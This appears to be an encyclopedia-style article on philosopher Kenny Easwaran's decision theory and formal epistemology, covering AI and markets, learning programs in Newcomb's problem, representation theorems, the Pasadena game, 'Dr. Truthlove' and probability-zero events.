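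Easwaran didn't say what he concluded from comparing AI with markets, and the comparison could support either side. Markets process a huge amount of information and can produce results that nobody in them wanted, such as a polluted river downstream of several well-run factories. If people have lived with such systems for centuries, perhaps AI is another problem of a familiar kind. But if markets do serious damage, they are an example of a powerful system that people find hard to correct, which is roughly what worried MIRI. Markets are also made of people, who can strike, vote or refuse to sell, whereas an AI system that didn't need people's cooperation couldn't be restrained in that way.

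Easwaran's work on groups helps explain the comparison. He gave a talk called "The City as a Group Agent" in November 2016, six months before the Reddit session, and published "The Concept of Rationality for a City" in 2019. He also gave a series of talks on collective agency with Reuben Stern. He treats rationality as a virtue of systems, which need not be single human beings but must have aims that guide their actions. He told one reader that a person whose desires had lost their connection to their actions would in some ways no longer be an agent. A city council that wants bus lanes and gets them built seems to have such aims. A market is a harder case because prices respond to what people want and can pay for, and it isn't clear that the market itself wants anything more.

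Yost and Mebius's 2026 video touches on the same clash between levels. One speaker says that a rational society is full of cooperators, while a rational person may be a defector, and compares this to how a rational person may do an irrational act. The remark sounds a lot like Easwaran, whom the video thanks, but the transcript doesn't name its speakers. The predictor in the video is a supercomputer, but the discussion is about free will, rationality and nuclear deterrence, not AI risk.

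Easwaran commented on AI in teaching under *Should Humanities Faculty Aim to Ban AI from Their Classrooms?* (2025), a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He argued for some humanities classes with AI and some without, just as there are mathematics classes with and without calculators. Daniel Weltman, another commenter, argued that students can't judge an AI's answers until they have practised thinking without one, so teachers should do their best to keep students away from AI. Easwaran replied that this holds in some classes but doesn't follow for all of them, since using AI is a skill too. He described AI's advice as usually "a bland averaging" of conventional wisdom, but thought it still worth having alongside an opinionated person's advice. When someone compared chatbots to blockchain and virtual reality, he answered that the public had never really taken those up, and that voice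 assistants were a better comparison because people did start using them before they fizzled.

### Decisions and decision rules in learning programs

The distinction between character and act closely parallels one in the mechanised causal graphs of 2023, which have separate variables for an agent's decision and the rule behind it. Counterfactual mugging shows why both variables are useful. If the coin lands heads, nobody asks the agent to pay, so there is no actual decision for the predictor to predict, and whether the agent gets the million depends only on its rule.

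The same distinction affects what a learning program would learn. Suppose a program plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly, tracks the average payoff from each act, and gradually shifts towards the act with the higher average. It currently chooses at random, with a 90% chance of taking one box in each round. If the predictor foresees each individual act, one-boxing averages $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so the program soon takes one box every time.

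Now suppose that the predictor knows only the program's rule, and fills the opaque box in a random 90% of rounds to match. One-boxing then averages $900,000 and two-boxing $901,000. As the program shifts towards two-boxing, the predictor fills the box less often, but two-boxing remains $1,000 better. The program eventually earns about $1,000 a round. This would take a long time, because the payoffs vary so much that the program would need millions of rounds to detect a $1,000 difference reliably.

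A different program might compare whole rules. It takes one box 90% of the time in one long run and 95% of the time in another, then keeps the rule that earned more. Against the same predictor, the first rule earns 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100 a round and the second earns $950,050, so this program ends up one-boxing and earning about $1,000,000 a round. In Easwaran's terms, the earlier program improves its acts and this one improves its character. A designer has to choose between them, and may do so without knowing about Newcomb's problem.

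## How Easwaran models an agent's values and beliefs

Every calculation about Newcomb's problem starts with numbers for the agent's credences and utilities, such as the credence that the million is in the box and the utility of a dollar. Easwaran prefers to start with credences and utilities, whereas many philosophers think that an agent's preferences come first and that credences and utilities only summarise them. Much of his other work in probability is about which features of these numbers correspond to anything in the agent.

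### From preferences to numbers

Suppose someone is indifferent between getting $10 if it rains tomorrow and getting $10 if they draw a red ball from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are red. Their credence in rain is presumably 0.3. If they are also indifferent between an orange and a fair coin toss for an apple or nothing, the orange's utility is presumably halfway between the utility of the apple and that of nothing.

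A *representation theorem* generalizes this kind of inference. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, there are credences and utilities for which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. One axiom is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A more demanding axiom is that the agent can compare any two acts, including acts nobody could perform.

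On the usual interpretation, having those credences and utilities is the same thing as having those preferences. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) objects that expected utility then can't guide anyone. People who apply decision theory usually assume that an agent with certain credences and utilities *ought* to prefer the act with the higher expected utility. But if the numbers only summarize the agent's preferences, the agent can't fail to prefer that act, and any mismatch means that someone ascribed the wrong numbers.

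Preferences also don't determine a single set of numbers. *Realism and representations in decision theory* credits this point to Zynda (2000). If we replace every credence with its square, so that a fair coin has a 0.25 "credence" of landing heads, and have the agent take square roots before calculating expected utilities, the agent makes the same choices as before. Someone who thinks credences are real has to explain whether this is a different psychology or only a different notation.

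### From numbers to preferences

Easwaran's alternative starts with the rule that an agent should prefer one act to another when the first dominates the second. This rule alone leaves many pairs of acts unranked. For example, it can't rank a coin toss that yields 3 units of utility on heads and none on tails against a certain 1 unit, because the toss is better on heads and worse on tails.

He therefore adds rules about when an agent should be indifferent. The agent should be indifferent to swapping the outcomes of two equally probable states, so winning on heads is as good as winning on tails. The agent should also be indifferent to losing some utility in one state and gaining the same amount in an equally probable state. Moving 1.5 units from heads to tails turns the toss into 1.5 units either way, which dominates 1 unit for certain. Since the original toss is as good as the adjusted one,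 the agent should prefer it to the certain unit. Expected utility gives the same answer, 1.5 against 1, but none of these steps involves multiplying a utility by a probability.

When states have unequal probabilities, the agent may need to divide them before trading. Suppose an act yields 8 units with 25% probability and nothing otherwise. If the agent can divide the remaining 75% into three equally probable parts, moving 2 units to each leaves 2 units in every state. Easwaran proves that when states are always divisible in this way, trades and dominance together give every strict preference that expected utility theory gives between acts with bounded utilities. He also proves that, under standard conditions, no series of swaps and trades can make an act equal to one that it dominates.

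The method can also compare acts whose expected utility is infinite. In the *St. Petersburg game*, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the player gets 2ⁿ units if that takes *n* tosses. Each possible length contributes 1 unit to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Adding 1 unit to every payoff leaves the expected utility infinite, but dominance ranks the improved game higher. Now suppose the player is offered the original game together with a separate coin toss that wins 3 units or loses 1. Moving 1.5 units from the winning side to the losing side leaves a bonus of 1.5 units on the winning side and 0.5 on the losing side, so the player should take the extra toss.

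The trading rule assumes that differences in utility are meaningful, so that the step from an orange to an apple can be the same size as the step from nothing to an orange. A representation theorem derives these differences from preferences among gambles, but Easwaran takes them for granted. A critic can fairly complain that he has assumed the numbers the theorems were supposed to justify. He admits that he hasn't explained what in an agent's psychology fixes the differences, and that the explanation might lead back to a representation theorem.

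Easwaran has a better answer for credences. The philosopher James Joyce argued that if an agent's credences break the laws of probability, there are others that obey those laws and are closer to the truth whatever the world is like. This argument assumes nothing about preferences except dominance. Easwaran hopes something similar will work for utilities. In the meantime, a defender of the orthodox view can get the numbers from a representation theorem and use Easwaran's rules to extend them to infinite cases.

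The trading rule also excludes some attitudes to risk. Someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as Buchak's theory allows, will prefer the levelled toss to the original one. Easwaran suspects that a modified trading rule would fit her theory, but he doesn't work one out. So the trading rule favours some theories of rational choice over others, and most of the commitment to expected utility seems to come from it.

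Easwaran's theory allows different acts to have different states, so it also needs a judgement about which states of one act correspond to which states of another. He leaves open whether to match the states in Newcomb's problem by the contents of the opaque box or, as Frederic Schick proposed, by whether the predictor was right.

### The Pasadena game

*Vexing Expectations* (Nover and Hájek 2004) introduced the *Pasadena game*, which has no definite expected utility, not even an infinite one. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss *n*, the player wins 2ⁿ/*n* units when *n* is odd and loses that amount when *n* is even.

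| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Payoff × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +2.67 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |

Adding the last column in this order gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which approaches the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. If we instead take one win and then two losses each time, the series becomes 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …. Subtracting the first loss in each group from the win gives 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is half the original series, so the total is about 0.35. Other orders can give any total, including plus or minus infinity. The terms of an expected utility aren't supposed to come in any particular order, so the game seems to have no expected utility.

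Terrence Fine showed that the standard axioms are consistent with any value for the game. In *Strong and weak expectations* (2008), Easwaran suggests using the long-run results of repeated plays to narrow this down. For a game with an ordinary expectation, the *strong law of large numbers* implies that the average payoff will, with probability 1, settle at that expectation and stay near it. The *weak law* implies only that after enough plays the average is very likely to be near the expectation, so it could still stray repeatedly, as long as it does so more and more rarely.

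The Pasadena game satisfies only the weaker condition. The chance that at least one play wins or loses more than 1,024 units is about 12% in 1,024 plays, and the chance that at least one wins or loses more than 1,048,576 units is about 6% in 1,048,576 plays. This chance keeps falling towards zero as the number of plays grows, so a huge payoff is less and less likely to shift the average much. The smaller payoffs come from the earlier tosses, so their contributions add up in the original order and the average tends to be near 0.69. But the chance falls so slowly that someone who played forever would keep getting payoffs large enough to move the average by about a unit. The game therefore has no strong expectation, but it has a *weak expectation* of about 0.69.

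In *Principal Values and Weak Expectations* (2014), Easwaran considers a game's *principal value*, which is the number one approaches by working out the expectation from only the wins and losses up to some limit, then raising that limit indefinitely. The Pasadena game's principal value is again 0.69, but some games with no weak expectation also have a principal value. In one such game, a further coin toss decides whether the player wins or loses the St. Petersburg payoff. Huge payoffs are too common for the average to settle down, so the game has no weak expectation. Its principal value is zero, since wins and losses cancel below any limit.

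Adding one unit to every payoff in that game, however, leaves it without a principal value. The limit can now fall between a large loss and the slightly larger win that used to cancel it, so the expectation keeps moving between about 0.5 and 1 as the limit rises. The new game is still clearly better than the original, and dominance ranks the two correctly without giving either a value.

Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. Easwaran raises a more general version of this worry in his 2014 paper on representation theorems. A good series of choices can include bad individual ones, and no finite number of plays guarantees a good result. He compares long-run arguments for expected utility to rule utilitarianism, which is in tension with valuing one play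 by its long-run average. The rules in the 2014 paper don't rank the Pasadena game against any fixed amount of utility, though Easwaran hoped that weak expectations might make this possible.

### Dr. Truthlove

Credences may not be basic features of the mind either. In "Dr. Truthlove" (2015), Easwaran considers an agent who has only yes-or-no beliefs and wants to believe truths and avoid falsehoods. Suppose a true belief has value *R*, a false belief has value −*W*, and having no belief about a claim has value 0. The expected value of believing a claim with probability *p* is then *pR* − (1 − *p*)*W*, which is positive when *p* is greater than *W*/(*R* + *W*). For someone who minds an error nine times as much as they value a truth, the threshold is 90%.

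Dr. Truthlove doesn't have to calculate any of this. Suppose some probability function puts everything she believes above the threshold and everything else below it, and gives every possible situation a nonzero probability. Her beliefs then have the highest expected score by that function. No other set of beliefs could do at least as well in every situation and better in some, because it would then have a higher expected score. Her beliefs are coherent in this sense, and we can describe her as if she had credences.

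Such beliefs can even contradict each other. Suppose she has written a book of 100 independent claims, each 97% likely to be true. The chance that at least one is false is about 95%. With a threshold of 90%, she should believe every claim in the book and also believe that the book contains a mistake. These 101 beliefs can't all be true, but giving up any one would lower her expected score.

The result starts from a probability function and shows that the matching beliefs are coherent. The *Introduction* to The Philosopher's Annual's selection of papers from 2015 points out that it remains open exactly which sets of beliefs have such a function. Many functions may also fit the same beliefs. Some might put a claim in the book at 93% and others at 97%, and there need be no fact about which is right. Her beliefs then don't settle whether she should take a bet that wins 1 unit if the claim is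 true and loses 19 if it is false, because that bet is worth taking only if the claim's probability is above 95%.

In 2017, Easwaran said that the view in the paper "probably isn't correct", although he had written as if he accepted it. He still thought it was useful, because describing people as having probabilities might help even if they had only yes-or-no beliefs. The view conflicts with the picture he recommended in 2014, in which credences are part of an agent's psychology and help determine what the agent ought to prefer.

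### Possible events with probability zero

Someone throws a dart at a board, and it is equally likely to land in any two regions of the same area. The chance that its exact centre lands on the vertical line through the middle is smaller than 1%, because the line lies inside a strip that takes up 1% of the board. By the same reasoning with thinner strips, the chance is smaller than any positive real number. But the dart could land there, so if the probability is zero, then zero doesn't always mean "impossible".

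Philosophers who accept *regularity* say that a rational agent gives credence 0 only to what it considers impossible. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms suggested in 1980 that the dart's chance of hitting the line is infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. They relied on the *hyperreal numbers*, a system that the mathematician Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s and that contains infinitesimals.

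One argument for regularity is that an agent must be able to learn that the dart hit the line. The usual definition of the probability of A given B divides the probability of both by the probability of B, so it is undefined when B has probability zero. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, replies that we don't have to use this definition. Karl Popper, for example, treated conditional probability as basic, so "in the upper half, given that it hit the line" can have a probability of 50% even if hitting the line has probability zero. Easwaran compared several accounts in a 2011 survey, *The Varieties of Conditional Probability*. That year he also wrote a two-part survey of Bayesianism, which models belief with credences and updates them on evidence.

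Another argument concerns bets. If an agent has zero credence that the dart will hit the line, it seems fair for the agent to give away a ticket that pays $1 if it does. But the agent might lose money this way and can't gain any. Easwaran replies that credences needn't settle everything. Both options have an expected value of zero, but the agent can break the tie by noticing that one includes a possible loss.

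This tie-breaker is hard to reconcile with his other 2014 paper. There he considers a rule of preferring an act that is better in some states and equal in the rest, but decides not to build on it. His reason is a case with infinitely many prizes at points around a circle, arranged so that rotating them makes the outcome worse at some points and better at none. The rotation doesn't change any probabilities, so he thinks the agent should be indifferent between the two arrangements. He says the conflict needs further research.

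Timothy Williamson has an argument that also counts against infinitesimals. Let *x* be the probability that a fair coin, tossed once per second forever, lands heads every time. The probability that every toss after the first lands heads is 2*x*, since that leaves out one 50% chance. If a second fair coin starts one second later, its tosses match the first coin's remaining tosses, so its probability of always landing heads should also be 2*x*. But it is also a fair coin tossed forever, so that probability should be *x*. Then *x* = 2*x*, and *x* is zero even if infinitesimals are allowed. Defenders of regularity must deny one of these equalities. Ruth Weintraub, for instance, holds that the second coin is more likely to land all heads than the first.

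Easwaran's own argument, which doesn't depend on when the coins start, assumes that the physical facts fix an agent's credences and that ordinary real numbers are enough to describe those facts. An agent could then have a hyperreal credence in an ordinary claim about darts or coins only if there were a function from real numbers to hyperreal ones. Proving from the standard axioms of set theory that such a function exists requires the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many selections without a rule for making them. Easwaran finds it implausible that the link between brains and beliefs is that complex. He concludes that physical agents don't have hyperreal credences in such claims, though mathematicians may still use hyperreals as a convenient tool.

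One reply is that relying on the axiom of choice doesn't make hyperreals impossible to specify. Easwaran notes that Kanovei and Shelah used the axiom in 2004 to define a particular hyperreal system. That seems a good answer to the complaint that nobody could say which infinitesimal is meant. It doesn't show that anything in a brain corresponds to an infinitesimal, but defenders of hyperreals may not bear the whole burden of proof. Most mathematicians accept the axiom of choice, and it isn't obvious why a theory of the mind should do without it.

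### Finding an agent's numbers

On Reddit in 2017, Easwaran said that anyone applying mathematics should work out which properties of the mathematical objects stand for real facts about the system. For example, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten doesn't change what the agent should do, so a utility of 50 means nothing by itself. The trading rule depends on how the gaps between outcomes compare.

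Even if an agent has definite credences and utilities, they may be hard to discover. Easwaran said that people struggle to work out their own, and that they mostly maximise expected value without noticing, as they form preferences. He thought explicit calculation was more useful when a group, such as a business or a government, had agreed on its values and probabilities. He had no objection to maximising expected utility with the right numbers, but thought rules of thumb would often work better for people who don't have those numbers.

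He was especially cautious about tiny chances of enormous benefits. Suppose a gamble has a stake of 1 unit and might return 5 billion. If the chance of winning is one in a billion, the gamble is worth 5 units, and if the chance is one in ten billion, it is worth half a unit. Whether someone should take the gamble depends on which of these chances matches their credence, and few people could tell.

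Easwaran suspected that several formal models of belief could work well, and that Bayesianism's advantage was its neat fit with decision theory. He thought people probably do something quite different from all of them. He compared the models to the old caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid. Physicists built a workable thermodynamics on that theory before they explained heat by the motion of molecules.
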